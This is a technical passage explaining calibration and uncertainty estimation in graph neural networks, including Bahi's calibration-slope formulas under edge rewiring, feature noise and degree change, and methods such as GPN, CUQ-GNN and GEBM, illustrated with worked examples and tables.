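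Medical statisticians already use the term "calibration slope". *Calibration*, an article on clinical prediction models, gives the slope a target value of 1 and explains that a lower value suggests risk estimates are too extreme. Bahi adds a formula that gives the slope without labels from the new graph, provided the homophily and the signal-to-noise ratio are known.

### Replacing real edges with random ones

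When only the homophily changes, from h_s on the source graph to h_t on the target graph, the slope is:

κ = [(2h_t − 1)/(2h_s − 1)] × [(1 + 4h_s(1 − h_s)ρ)/(1 + 4h_t(1 − h_t)ρ)]

The left-hand ratio is the change in signal, and the right-hand ratio is the inverse of the change in variance. If the target is more homophilic than the source, say h_t = 0.9, then κ is 1.61. Predictions made with 88% confidence are then correct 96% of the time, and the best temperature is 0.62.

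Random rewiring lowers homophily. Suppose a share r of the edges, chosen at random, get new random endpoints. With K equally large classes, a random edge joins two nodes of the same class with probability 1/K, so:

h_target = (1 − r)h_source + r/K

This formula is not in Bahi's paper, but it follows from the balanced classes. Rewiring half the edges in the example gives h = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65. The signal halves, from 0.6 to 0.3, and the variance rises by a sixth, so κ = 0.5 × 1.64/1.91 = 0.43.

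The next table shows the effect of rewiring more edges. Its mean confidences and accuracies are calculated from Bahi's equations for ten neighbours per paper. Bahi does not report them.

| Edges rewired | h | κ | True accuracy at a stated 88% | Mean confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 1.00 | 88% | 93% | 93% |
| A quarter | 0.725 | 0.68 | 80% | 90% | 86% |
| Half | 0.65 | 0.43 | 70% | 87% | 75% |
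| All | 0.50 | 0 | 50% | 85% | 50% |

Confidence falls, as the axioms require, but much too little. When half the edges are random, accuracy has dropped by 18 points and mean confidence by only 6. On a completely random graph, the GNN is still 85% confident on average. Some papers' neighbours will lean clearly towards one topic by chance, and the GNN multiplies that leaning by 7.3 as if it were evidence of the paper's topic.

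A temperature of 1/0.43 = 2.33 would correct the confidence on the half-rewired graph but leave accuracy at 75%, below the 84% available from the paper's own score. *Matcha* analyses the same kind of graph with a GNN that adds a node's own features to the weighted average of its neighbours. In one example, each node has ten neighbours, all initially of its own class. When homophily falls to 0.5, the old weighting classifies only 62% of nodes correctly, while setting the neighbours' weight to zero raises accuracy to 84%. Moving the decision threshold would not help, because the averages of the two classes now overlap.

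If h_t falls below one half, κ becomes negative. At h_t = 0.35, the predictions made with 88% confidence are right only 30% of the time. Rescaling by a positive temperature cannot correct this, because it never changes the predicted class. With two balanced classes, random rewiring cannot make κ negative, because it moves homophily towards one half but never past it.

### More than two classes, and a bound on the error

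With K classes, Bahi takes the class centres to be equally far from one another and shows that averaging multiplies the centre of a node's class by:

c = (hK − 1)/(K − 1)

This equals 2h − 1 for two classes and is zero at h = 1/K, where neighbours are no more likely than random nodes to share the node's class. Substituting the rewiring formula into it shows that the new c is exactly (1 − r) times the old one, which Bahi's paper does not mention. Rewiring half the edges therefore halves the signal, whether there are 2 classes or 18.

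Bahi concludes that a single temperature is enough for any number of classes, because the change in signal scales all the logits alike. This is less secure than the two-class result. The best temperature also depends on the variance, and with three or more classes, the part of the variance that comes from the neighbours' topics has a different shape for each class. The true probabilities are therefore no longer an exact rescaling of the model's. Bahi does not derive the slope for that case, and the simulations with three, four and five classes confirm the formula for c, which is a weaker claim than that a single temperature is enough.

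For two classes, Bahi also gives an upper limit on miscalibration:

ECE ≤ ¼ × |κ − 1| × (mean size of the logits)

The factor of 1/4 is the maximum slope of the logistic function. Bahi suggests using the bound as an early warning because the mean size of the logits can be computed without labels, although κ still has to be estimated. The bound can be far too pessimistic. For the half-rewired graph, it allows an ECE of 0.45, but the actual ECE is 0.12, the difference between the mean confidence and the accuracy in the table.

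### Adding noise to the features

Suppose now that the edges stay as they were, and every score picks up extra noise whose variance is γ times the original. The signal does not change and the variance grows, which gives:

κ = (4h(1 − h)ρ + 1)/(4h(1 − h)ρ + 1 + γ)

Here ρ is the ratio on the source graph. Since γ is positive, κ is always below 1, so in this model noise can only cause overconfidence. Doubling the noise variance gives γ = 1 and κ = 1.64/2.64 = 0.62. Predictions made with 88% confidence are then right 78% of the time, and the best temperature is 1.61.

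The slope falls further in more homophilic graphs. Doubling the noise gives κ = 0.50 with perfect homophily and κ = 0.66 with h = 0.65. At lower homophily, much of the variance already comes from the mixture of topics, so the extra noise increases it by a smaller proportion. The lower slope does not make homophilic graphs the most miscalibrated overall, because their predictions are more often right to begin with.

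The following figures again extend Bahi's equations to mean confidence and accuracy, for ten neighbours per paper.

| Noise variance, relative to source | κ | Mean confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 93.1% | 93.1% |
| 2 | 0.62 | 92.4% | 87.9% |
| 5 | 0.29 | 92.8% | 78.8% |
| 10 | 0.15 | 93.9% | 72.0% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 97.7% | 57.5% |

As feature noise increases, mean confidence dips slightly and then rises. Anyone monitoring it would see almost no change until the noise was extreme, when the predictions would appear more certain. Rewiring is easier to detect because it moves the logits towards zero. Noise spreads them around the same mean, so some cross zero and produce errors, while others move further from zero and produce more confident predictions.

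As the noise grows without bound, the share of logits near zero vanishes, so mean confidence tends to 100%. Accuracy tends to 50%, because the signal becomes negligible compared with the noise. The axiom on a node's own features requires a model to return to its prior instead when the features are very unusual. A linear model cannot do this, because its logit is always proportional to the score.

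### Features that all move the same way

Bahi describes the noise result as one about "covariate shift", a general term for changes in the inputs, but the result holds for noise that averages to zero. *Matcha* considers a different shift, in which the features of both classes move by the same amount in the same direction, as they might if a new text-extraction program counted every word slightly more often. The two classes remain as separable as before, so a new decision threshold restores all the lost accuracy.

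The same use of Bayes' rule gives the effect on confidence, although neither paper derives it. If every score in the example rises by 0.14, every logit rises by 1, and a prediction with logit t has true log-odds of t − 1 instead of t. Among predictions stated at 88%, those of "genetics" are now right 73% of the time and those of "astronomy" 95%. No temperature can correct both, because the GNN is overconfident about "genetics" and underconfident about "astronomy". Subtracting 1 from every logit does correct both. In the medical literature, the *Calibration* article lists a calibration intercept alongside the slope, and this kind of error appears in the intercept. Bahi's theory has a slope but no intercept because it assumes that the classes stay symmetric around zero.

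### Bahi's simulations

Bahi tested the formula on two-class graphs generated from the CSBM. The source homophily was 0.8, ρ was 1, and the target homophily ranged from 0.55 to 0.9. The slope measured from the labels followed the formula over the whole range, for both overconfidence and underconfidence. ECE was 0.004 when the target homophily was near the source value and reached 0.25 farther away. The best temperature reduced it to 0.02 or less.

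In a wider test, Bahi varied the source homophily, the target homophily and the signal-to-noise ratio together, and compared the predicted temperature 1/κ with the temperature that best fitted the labelled target data. For temperatures between roughly 0.5 and 3, the correlation was 0.99 and the mean error was 0.11.

These are good results, but the test graphs met the theory's assumptions, with Gaussian features, balanced classes and the same homophily everywhere. The simulations therefore mainly check the approximation that a node has many neighbours. Bahi reports that the formula is accurate to within a few percent at about 20 neighbours, and less accurate where target accuracy is close to 50% or 100%. Bahi also adds noise and rewires edges in five real graphs, and bases a correction method called STAC on the formula.

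Bahi derived a second version for a GNN that includes the node itself in the average. With ten neighbours, rewiring half the edges then gives κ = 0.49 instead of 0.43, because a paper's own score stays informative when its links are rewired. As h falls, the signal vanishes at 0.45 instead of 0.5. In the simulations, this version matched the behaviour of a GCN on heterophilic graphs more closely than the basic formula did.

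### Deleted and added edges

Bahi describes the slope as independent of degree, the number of neighbours a node has. This is true only if source and target nodes have equal degrees. The variance of the average contains d, and in the proof the d of the target graph cancels against the d of the source graph. If the degrees differ, the cancellation leaves a factor behind, and the formula for a change of homophily becomes:

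κ = (d_target/d_source) × (the value for equal degrees)

This correction is not in Bahi's paper. It matters for most real edge shifts, which add or delete edges as well as moving them.

| Change to the example graph | Neighbours | h | κ | True accuracy at a stated 88% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the edges deleted at random | 5 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 73% |
| Half the edges rewired | 10 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 70% |
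| Number of edges doubled with random ones | 20 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 85% |
| Number of edges doubled at the same homophily | 20 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 98% |

Deleting edges at random makes the GNN overconfident, with accuracy falling from 93% to 85% while mean confidence stays at 92%. The average of 5 neighbours has twice the variance of the average of 10, but the GNN still multiplies that average by 7.3. The formula for equal degrees would predict no miscalibration here, because homophily stays at 0.8.

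Doubling the number of edges by adding random ones damages calibration much less than rewiring half of the original edges, even though homophily ends up at 0.65 in both cases. All the original neighbours remain in the average, and the larger number of neighbours nearly makes up for the weaker signal. Accuracy still falls to 83%. Predicting how a graph's calibration will change therefore requires knowing the change in degree as well as the change in homophily.

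The dependence on degree comes from dividing by the number of neighbours. If a GNN sums its neighbours' scores instead, the mean and variance of the logit both grow in proportion to d, so κ stays the same and deleting edges shrinks the logits by the right amount. Kipf and Welling's GCN divides by the square roots of both nodes' degrees. If we ignore the node's own features, the same algebra gives a slope that grows with the square root of the node's degree when its neighbours' degrees stay the same.

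### Nodes that need different temperatures

Bahi proves that if every node has the same slope, a single temperature gives the best possible probabilities, and varying the temperature across nodes can only make them worse. Fitting a temperature to each node therefore helps only when slopes differ. The proof is sound, but requiring equal slopes is a stricter condition than it looks.

Differences in degree alone are enough to make a single temperature fail. Suppose a paper with 10 neighbours is calibrated, as in the example. On the same graph, with no shift, a paper with 5 neighbours has κ = 0.5 and a paper with 20 has κ = 2. A global temperature would have to be a compromise, leaving the model overconfident on poorly connected papers and underconfident on well-connected ones. One temperature therefore suffices only if nodes have similar degrees, at least for GNNs that take an average.

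The two kinds of error can partly cancel in an overall ECE. In *HoTS*, Tae, Hwang and Lee (2026) calibrated a graph attention network, which learns the weights in its average, on a network of Reddit posts. With one global temperature, its overall ECE was 1.0%, but a version of ECE that groups nodes by degree was 3.2%. For a GCN on the same data, however, grouping by degree lowered the figure from 2.4% to 1.9%.

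Local homophily, the share of a particular node's neighbours that belong to its class, also varies. Even if every paper in the example links to its own topic with probability 0.8, about 3% of papers will have five or fewer neighbours on their own topic out of ten. Tae and colleagues analyse a CSBM in which local homophily is known for each node and the GNN includes the node itself. They derive the best temperature as:

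T = v/(μ(1 + d × c))

Here c is again (hK − 1)/(K − 1), calculated from the node's local homophily, and d is the average degree. The temperature applies to scores that measure how well the averaged features match each class centre. In the example, T is 1/7 for a node with 80% of its neighbours in its own class and 1 for a node whose neighbours are evenly split. If a model used the first node's temperature for both, a confidence of 88% for the second node would correspond to an actual probability of 57%.

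This is consistent with Bahi's proof because the two papers condition on different information. Bahi considers all nodes with a given logit together, so variation in their neighbourhoods is part of the variance. Tae and colleagues separate these nodes by local homophily, which allows a better answer but requires the true labels. A practical method has to estimate local homophily, and errors weaken the estimate's relation to the best temperature. In Tae and colleagues' simulations, a fitted exponent that should be 1 fell from 1.01 with exact values of local homophily to 0.18 with the noisiest estimates.

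Some evidence suggests that the difference matters on real data. Across 18 datasets, Tae and colleagues measured how local homophily relates to whether a GCN's prediction is correct, after accounting for confidence and degree. The correlation was 0.38, compared with at most 0.04 in absolute value for three other structural measures, including how tightly a node's neighbours are linked to one another. So nodes with the same confidence and degree differ in reliability. However, Tae and colleagues calculated homophily from the true labels, so 0.38 is an upper limit on what a deployed model could exploit.

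A shift can also create differences between nodes. If a fault damages only some abstracts, papers that cite many of them need a higher temperature than papers that cite none. Whether one temperature is enough then depends on how widely the fault has spread.

### What a linear model cannot show

Bahi accepts that the formulas hold only qualitatively for deep, nonlinear GNNs. The example with a single neighbour shows one reason. However high that neighbour's score, it can only establish that the neighbour is about genetics. A genetics paper's neighbour shares its topic only 80% of the time, so the true probability that the paper itself is about genetics can't exceed 80%, but a linear GNN can predict a higher one. This error shrinks with more neighbours, which is why the theory needs large degrees.

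*Understanding Non-linearity in Graph Neural Networks from the Perspective of Bayesian Inference* (Wei, Yin and colleagues, 2022) derives the best way to combine a node with its neighbours in a two-class CSBM. The optimal rule converts each neighbour's features into log-odds and cuts them off at ±log(h/(1 − h)) before adding them up. At h = 0.8 the limit is log 4 = 1.39, so no neighbour can change the odds by more than a factor of four. At h = 0.5 the limit is zero, so the rule ignores the neighbours. The cut-off can be built from two ReLUs, which are common in GNNs and replace negative numbers with zero. Computing probabilities, rather than only the most likely class, requires a smooth curve instead of the sharp cut-off.

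A cut-off reduces overconfidence under extreme noise but does not eliminate it. If the scores of ten neighbours become pure noise of enormous size, the linear GNN's mean confidence tends to 100%. With the cut-off, each neighbour contributes +1.39 or −1.39 at random, and mean confidence is 85%, as calculated from the formula of Wei and colleagues. Accuracy is 50% in both cases. The cut-off also applies only to neighbours, so noise in the paper's own score would still have its full effect.

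Wei and colleagues find that the nonlinear rule classifies clearly better than a linear one only when features are much more informative than links, and that it is then also more robust to shifts in the features. Otherwise, the two make almost the same number of errors. This supports Bahi's choice of a linear model for many ordinary graphs, where features are only moderately informative. Their results concern accuracy, though, and two equally accurate models can differ greatly in confidence.

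Bahi's formula also covers only one round of averaging, while most GNNs use two or more. Each round multiplies the signal by 2h − 1, so rewiring half the edges leaves half the signal after one round and a quarter after two, if the graph has few short loops. The variance is harder to work out, and κ may not simply square, because papers two links away that are reached through the same neighbour tend to share that neighbour's topic and are not independent.

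The effect of rewiring also depends on how well calibrated the GNN is on the source graph. Bahi assumes perfect calibration there, but trained GNNs are often underconfident. Rewiring multiplies the slope κ by the same factor whatever its initial value, so a GNN with κ = 1.5 on the source graph would have κ ≈ 1.5 × 0.68 ≈ 1.03 after a quarter of its edges were rewired. Its calibration would improve while its accuracy fell from 93% to 86%. With half the edges rewired, κ would be 0.64 and the GNN would be overconfident. Measuring only ECE could therefore make mild rewiring look harmless or even beneficial, and would not show that the model was already moving towards overconfidence.

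## How graph models turn features and neighbours into confidence

In Bahi's linear model, mean confidence approaches 100% as feature noise grows, because the logit is always proportional to the score. The kind of nonlinearity most GNNs use doesn't prevent this, and several popular uncertainty scores fail for the same reason. Models that avoid the problem estimate how familiar a node is, and differ mainly in whether they do this before or after combining the node with its neighbours.

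### Why extreme features produce high confidence

Most neural networks alternate weighted sums with ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. As long as no ReLU switches between these two states, the whole network computes one weighted sum plus a constant. For example, a network with one input x and two ReLUs could compute the gap between two logits as:

gap = 2 × ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 3)

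The gap is zero up to x = 1, rises by 2 per unit of x until x = 3, and rises by 1 per unit after that. No ReLU switches beyond x = 3, so the gap keeps growing at that last rate indefinitely. Confidence rises from 88% at x = 2, where the gap is 2, to 99.998% at x = 10, where the gap is 11.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that almost every ReLU classifier approaches full confidence in one class when an input x is multiplied by an ever larger factor δ. Each on-off pattern of the ReLUs corresponds to a region of the input space, and the number of patterns is finite. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one never returns to it. Scaling x moves it along a straight line, so it eventually stays in one region. There the logits are δVx + a, with a fixed matrix V and vector a.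 The gaps between logits grow linearly with δ, so the probability of one class tends to 1. The proof requires only that no two classes have identical rows in V, and it excludes a negligible set of inputs.

Temperature scaling does not help, because with a temperature of 2 the input still reaches the same confidence once it is about twice as large. Hein and colleagues conclude that no technique that works only on the classifier's output can identify such inputs.

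Their argument also applies to graphs, although their paper is not about them. A GCN averages with weights that depend only on the links. This average is a weighted sum, so the GCN is still piecewise linear in the features of all its nodes together. If one node's features grow, they eventually dominate the logits of every node that includes them in its average. In the six-paper example, B's faulty file contained "orbit" nine times, which made the model classify paper A as astronomy with 73% confidence. The next table shows the model's output for A under worse versions of the fault.

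| Uses of "orbit" in B's file | A's averages ("gene", "orbit") | A's confidence in astronomy |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.75, 2.75 | 73% |
| 18 | 1.75, 5.00 | 96% |
| 90 | 1.75, 23.00 | over 99.99% |

More neighbours would dilute B's influence, but only by a fixed factor, which a larger fault would cancel.

The theorem assumes that features can grow without limit. Pixel values cannot, as Hein and colleagues point out, and neither can features that record only whether a word occurs. Bounded features can still be far from the training data. The citation graph CoraML has 2,879 word features, and the average paper uses about 50 of them, according to Stadler and colleagues. A fault that switched each feature on with probability one half would give a paper about 1,440 words. The theorem also doesn't cover graph attention networks, because their averaging weights depend on the features.

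High confidence far from the training data depends on the architecture. Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks instead give every class nearly the same probability there, because their logits are sums of terms that shrink towards zero with distance from the training points.

### What dropout, ensembles and energy add

Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles compare several predictions for the same node. Dropout runs one network repeatedly with random units switched off, while an ensemble trains several networks from different random starting points. The usual epistemic score is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. It is high when the individual predictions are confident but disagree.

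On extreme features, each network in an ensemble assigns almost all its probability to one class, so the ensemble's average is close to the share of networks predicting each class. With ten networks, the epistemic score is about zero if all predict astronomy, 0.33 nats if one predicts a different class, and 0.69 if they split evenly between two classes. Making the features more extreme doesn't change these shares. Ulmer and Cinà (2020) prove in *Know Your Limits* that four common scores, including this one, settle at a fixed level as one feature grows, provided that every feature affects every logit in the final region. The level depends on how the networks happen to disagree. Networks trained on the same graph and labels may well agree, in which case the score stays low even though the features are extreme.

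Disagreement sometimes exposes extreme features. Meneghini and colleagues tested S-BGCN-K, a GNN that outputs Dirichlet counts and uses dropout, on the citation graph PubMed. When they added Gaussian noise to the features, the model's epistemic score detected the noisy nodes with an AUROC of 1.00. Its aleatoric score had an AUROC of 0.001, so almost every noisy node had a less ambiguous prediction than almost every clean one, as expected from the ReLU argument. When the noise consisted of random zeros and ones instead, the epistemic score's AUROC was only 0.29.

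Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, seem to contradict Ulmer and Cinà. They show that putting a Gaussian distribution over a ReLU network's weights prevents arbitrarily high confidence, and that even an approximation that takes little compute is enough. A calculation reconciles the two results. Suppose the gap between two logits on an extreme input is δw, where w is Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s. As δ grows, each sampled network becomes certain, and the average confidence tends to the probability that w is positive, which is 84% if m = s and 98% if m = 2s. Confidence therefore levels off below 100%, but not necessarily near 50%.

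A GNN ensemble also normally leaves out uncertainty about the edges, because all its networks are trained on the same ones. Meneghini and colleagues estimated the probability of each edge, drew 25 alternative versions of the graph, and trained four networks on each. As synthetic graphs grew from 500 to 10,000 nodes, the epistemic uncertainty of these ensembles fell by 94% for GCNs and by 61% for graph attention networks, while that of ordinary ten-network ensembles did not fall consistently. The new ensembles' uncertainty therefore better reflects how much information the data contain, although the experiment did not test shifted graphs.

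Energy uses information that the softmax discards. It is minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, and a low value should mean that a node is familiar. The logits (1, 1) and (5, 5) both give 50%, but their energies are −1.69 and −5.69. But extreme features also produce large logits. Paper A's energy is −2.63 before the fault and −23 when B's file contains "orbit" 90 times, so the fault makes A look much more familiar.

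Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and Günnemann (2024) show how general this failure is in *Energy-based Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks*. Energy defines a probability density over features only if the exponential of minus the energy has a finite integral, and the integral is infinite if any class's logit keeps growing in any unbounded region. If the weights pointed in random directions, the chance of a finite integral would be (1/2)^(C × L), where C is the number of classes and L the number of unbounded regions. With seven classes and ten regions, that is about 1 in 10^21. They expect the chance to be even lower for trained networks, since training pushes logits up. On CoraML, using a GCN's energy to detect nodes with Gaussian noise gave an AUROC of 0.26, far worse than chance.

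### Graph Posterior Network step by step

Graph Posterior Network (GPN) measures how familiar each node's own features are before combining neighbours. An encoder, an ordinary ReLU network that does not use the edges, first compresses a node's features into a short vector z. On CoraML, it turns the 2,879 word features into 16 numbers.

GPN then fits one probability density per class to these vectors. It uses normalising flows, which bend a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, into a more complex shape while keeping the total probability at 1. The density for genetics is high near clusters of training papers on genetics. If the encoder maps an unusual abstract far from every cluster, its density is low under every class.

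Multiplying each density by a constant called the certainty budget turns it into a pseudo-count:

own count for class c = budget × density of z under class c

The budget is large because densities in many dimensions are tiny. For 16 dimensions it is (4π)^8, or about 620 million. A standard Gaussian in 16 dimensions peaks at about 4 × 10^−7, which, multiplied by the budget, gives a count of 256. This is not the number of similar papers GPN was trained on, since only about 150 papers in CoraML had training labels.

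The next step spreads the counts by personalised PageRank. Imagine a random walk that starts at paper A, returns to A with probability 0.1 at each step, and otherwise follows a random link. The share of time it spends at paper u is u's weight in A's prediction. The weights add up to 1 and are mostly larger for nearby papers. GPN approximates them with ten rounds of averaging, then computes:

spread count of A for class c = Σ_u weight(A, u) × own count of u for class c

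Finally, GPN performs a Bayesian update by adding a prior count of 1 for each class, which gives the counts of its Dirichlet distribution.

GPN trains the encoder and the densities together, by minimising this loss on labelled nodes:

loss = ψ(total count) − ψ(count of the true class) − λ × (entropy of the Dirichlet distribution)

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large numbers. With counts of (11, 1), the first two terms come to 0.09 if the first class is correct and 3.02 if the second is. Extra evidence for the true class always reduces these terms, so on their own they would push the counts up without limit. The entropy term counteracts this by rewarding a spread-out distribution, and λ sets the strength of this reward.

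Meneghini and colleagues derive a formula for the ideal result of training, which implies that the best total count is the number of classes plus 1/λ. Stadler and colleagues used λ = 0.001 on CoraML, which has seven classes, so the ideal total there is 1,007 however many papers the graph contains. This explains why GPN's epistemic uncertainty stayed flat as synthetic graphs grew. GPN's evidence can still rank familiar nodes above unfamiliar ones, but its absolute size mostly reflects the designers' choice of λ.

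Stadler and colleagues also trained variants of GPN with some steps removed or changed. The results below are for CoraML's validation nodes, and the last column is the AUROC for detecting nodes from classes left out of training.

| Variant | Accuracy | ECE | Left-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Densities, no spreading | 52% | 0.08 | 0.70 |
| Spreading only after training | 77% | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| Full GPN | 82% | 0.13 | 0.87 |
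| Spreading the logarithms of the counts | 83% | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| Spreading without densities (APPNP) | 82% | 0.08 | 0.85 |

Spreading accounts for most of the accuracy, and it works best when it is part of training. On this graph, the densities do not improve accuracy over APPNP, a GNN that spreads ordinary predictions, and they slightly worsen calibration. They should therefore help mainly when features are unlike the training data.

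### The three theorems

Stadler and colleagues prove one theorem for each axiom. For a node's own features, they prove that if a node has no neighbours and its features grow without limit, its counts tend to zero and its prediction returns to the prior. The proof relies on piecewise linearity, as does that of Hein and colleagues. Because the encoder is piecewise linear, z eventually moves to infinity in a straight line. This would make an ordinary classifier certain, but GPN takes its evidence from a density. A density has a total probability of 1, so if its slope is bounded it must fall to zero at infinity, and GPN's evidence also falls to zero.

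The proof requires the rows of the encoder's matrix to be independent, so that extreme features cannot cancel out in z. It also covers only the limit, so a finite fault may leave z inside a cluster, especially if it affects features the encoder has learned to discard because they don't help with classification.

For epistemic uncertainty, the theorem is that a node's evidence rises when a neighbour's evidence rises. Summing the spreading formula over the classes shows that a node's total evidence after spreading is a weighted average of its neighbours' totals before spreading. The weights are all positive, so raising any neighbour's total raises the node's total. This holds whichever class the neighbour's evidence supports, so a confidently wrong neighbour also makes the node more certain.

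The theorem on aleatoric uncertainty has two parts. One is that the entropy of a node's averaged prediction is at least a weighted average of its neighbours' entropies, because a mixture of distributions never has less entropy than the distributions have on average. Each neighbour's weight in this average is its PageRank weight multiplied by its evidence, so GPN also has the "certainty pulls" property.

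The other part concerns conflict. Suppose a neighbour moves a little probability from the node's leading class to another class, and the node's averaged probabilities for these classes are p and q. The node's entropy then changes at a rate proportional to log(p/q), so it rises while p is larger than q, stops changing when they are equal, and falls once q is larger. Conflict therefore increases ambiguity only while the original class leads. This condition is in the proof but not in the theorem's wording.

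### Rewiring that neither score detects

A small example shows why the condition matters. A paper gets all its evidence from five equally weighted neighbours, each with 10 counts for the correct class and none for the other. The prior is (1, 1). Ruining a neighbour's features reduces its counts to zero, and rewiring an edge replaces a neighbour with a paper that has 10 counts for the wrong class.

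| Change | Counts | Probability of the correct class | Entropy (nats) | Total count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (11, 1) | 0.92 | 0.29 | 12 |
| Two neighbours ruined | (7, 1) | 0.88 | 0.38 | 8 |
| Four neighbours ruined | (3, 1) | 0.75 | 0.56 | 4 |
| Two edges rewired | (7, 5) | 0.58 | 0.68 | 12 |
| Four edges rewired | (3, 9) | 0.25 | 0.56 | 12 |
| All five edges rewired | (1, 11) | 0.08 | 0.29 | 12 |

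As in the earlier example with paper A, ruined features lower the total, while a little rewiring raises the entropy instead. With four edges rewired, the model gives the wrong class a probability of 0.75, and the entropy has fallen to the same value as with four ruined neighbours, where the prediction is correct. After the fifth edge is rewired, both scores are exactly what they were before any damage, so no threshold on either could detect the rewiring.

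Rewiring escapes detection in this way only if the new edges mostly lead to the same class. When all five edges get random endpoints and there are two equally common classes, at least four edges lead to the wrong class 19% of the time. With seven equally common classes, the chance that at least four lead to the same wrong class is only 1%. Random rewiring therefore usually leaves visible conflict between neighbours when there are many classes or many neighbours. A fault with a single cause, such as a program that replaces one journal's references with another's, can be worse than random damage.

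Comparing the final prediction with one made from the paper's own features alone might still help. GPN computes this feature-based prediction before it spreads the counts, and a paper with a clear genetics abstract surrounded by astronomy papers would stand out. However, the two predictions also differ whenever neighbours correct a misleading abstract, which is the reason for using neighbours.

### Combining neighbours before estimating density

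CUQ-GNN, by Damke and Hüllermeier, reverses GPN's order. It first passes the features through an ordinary GNN, which learns how to combine neighbours, and then fits the class densities to the GNN's output. Evidence therefore measures how familiar a node and its neighbourhood are together.

In this example, z is a single number. Genetics papers cluster around +3 and astronomy papers around −3, both with a standard deviation of 1. A paper at the centre of a cluster gets 100 counts for that cluster's class. The table compares GPN with a CUQ-GNN whose GNN averages the neighbours' values of z. A ruined neighbour has z = 300. Each model adds a prior of (1, 1).

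| Neighbours | GPN | CUQ-GNN with a plain average |
|---|---|---|
| One genetics, one astronomy | 50%, total 102 | 50%, total 4 |
| Four genetics, one ruined | genetics 99%, total 82 | 50%, total 2 |
| Five astronomy, all by rewiring | astronomy 99%, total 102 | astronomy 99%, total 102 |

When neighbours conflict, their average falls in the gap between the clusters, so CUQ-GNN assigns little evidence and treats the conflict as epistemic uncertainty. A single corrupted neighbour can pull the average away from both clusters, which raises the model's uncertainty but loses an answer that GPN would have kept. Rewiring the node to five papers on the same wrong topic puts it in the middle of the wrong cluster, where neither model flags it as uncertain. A trained CUQ-GNN can learn a better rule than a plain average, so these figures illustrate a risk and don't predict its behaviour.

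The tests show a similar trade-off between accuracy and detecting noisy nodes. With Gaussian noise in some of CoraML's features, the version of CUQ-GNN that uses PageRank spreading had an accuracy of 27%, but its evidence detected the noisy nodes with an AUROC of 0.91. LOP-GPN, which mixes whole distributions, had an accuracy of 82% but an AUROC of 0.60 on the same measure. Detection also depends on the choice of GNN. In the PubMed tests by Meneghini and colleagues, CUQ-GNN's epistemic score detected Gaussian noise with an AUROC of 0.99 when the model used PageRank spreading and 0.68 when it used graph attention.

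Damke and Hüllermeier report that, on unperturbed features, CUQ-GNN is much more accurate than GPN on some graphs. On the large citation graph OGBN Arxiv, with some classes left out of training, CUQ-GNN reached 74% accuracy and GPN 55%. Stadler and colleagues had reported 74% for GPN in the same kind of test, so this gap may come from differences in training.

### Energy at three scales

GEBM, the energy-based method of Fuchsgruber and colleagues, works on an already trained GNN. It runs the GNN with all edges removed, so that each node's logits depend only on its own features. It then corrects the energy with a Gaussian fitted to the outputs for each class's training nodes. On extreme features, the logits grow in proportion to the size of the features, but the Gaussian penalty grows with the square of that size, so it eventually dominates. Fuchsgruber and colleagues prove that the corrected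 energy rises far from the data.

GEBM calculates three energies for every node:

- Independent energy uses only the node's own features.
- Group energy calculates each node's energy first, then averages it over neighbours.
- Local energy averages the logits over neighbours first, then calculates the energy.

When neighbours conflict, it matters whether their logits are averaged before or after the energy is computed. If two neighbours have logits of (4, 0) and (0, 4), each has an energy of −4.02, so the group energy is also −4.02. Averaging the logits first gives (2, 2) and a local energy of −2.69. If both neighbours had logits of (4, 0), the group and local energies would both be −4.02. Under local energy, conflict therefore counts as a sign of epistemic uncertainty, contrary to the axiom that Günnemann, one of GEBM's designers, had helped to write. The final score is a soft maximum of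 the three energies, so one high energy is enough to flag a node.

Fuchsgruber and colleagues measured each part's contribution by the AUROC for detecting three kinds of shifted node. In the last column, the shifted nodes are those with the lowest homophily, which they removed from the training graph.

| Score | Left-out classes | Gaussian noise | Low-homophily nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent energy | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
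| Local energy | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Group energy | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| All three, without the Gaussian correction | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| All three, with the correction (GEBM) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

Each of the energies that GEBM combines is best at one task. The combined score is never the best, but it is the only one without a serious weakness. Without the Gaussian correction, almost every noisy node scores as more familiar than the clean ones. GEBM had the best average rank across all the datasets tested, and its weakest results were on nodes with few or unimportant links.

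When each word is switched on with probability one half, GEBM's AUROC is 0.995 on the Coauthor CS graph, 0.95 on CoraML and 0.64 on Amazon Photos. The scores probably differ because this noise is further from real data on some graphs than on others. It produces about 57 times the usual number of words on Coauthor CS and 29 times on CoraML, but only 1.4 times on Amazon Photos, where real products already use about a third of all the words. The guarantee about extreme features helps little with noise that mild.

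GEBM leaves the GNN's predictions and confidence unchanged. In the example with 90 uses of "orbit", it could flag paper A, but the GNN would still label A "astronomy" with over 99.99% confidence. Fuchsgruber and colleagues therefore also describe a version that uses the exponential of minus the corrected energy as a node's own counts, then spreads them and adds a prior, as GPN does. Nodes with extreme features then contribute almost no evidence to their neighbours. As Gaussian noise affected more nodes, this version stayed about as accurate as GPN, while the version without the correction quickly became less accurate.

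### Density over all layers

GPN and GEBM both spread scores along edges, so they depend on homophily. In their 2025 study of heterophilic graphs, Fuchsgruber and colleagues use information theory to find an alternative. In an ordinary network, each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output alone, so information about the label can be lost from layer to layer but never gained. This rule is called the data processing inequality. A GNN doesn't obey it, because each layer also brings in nodes one link further away. The study derives an equation for this case:

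information after layer i + 1 = information after layer i − net loss + gain from more distant nodes

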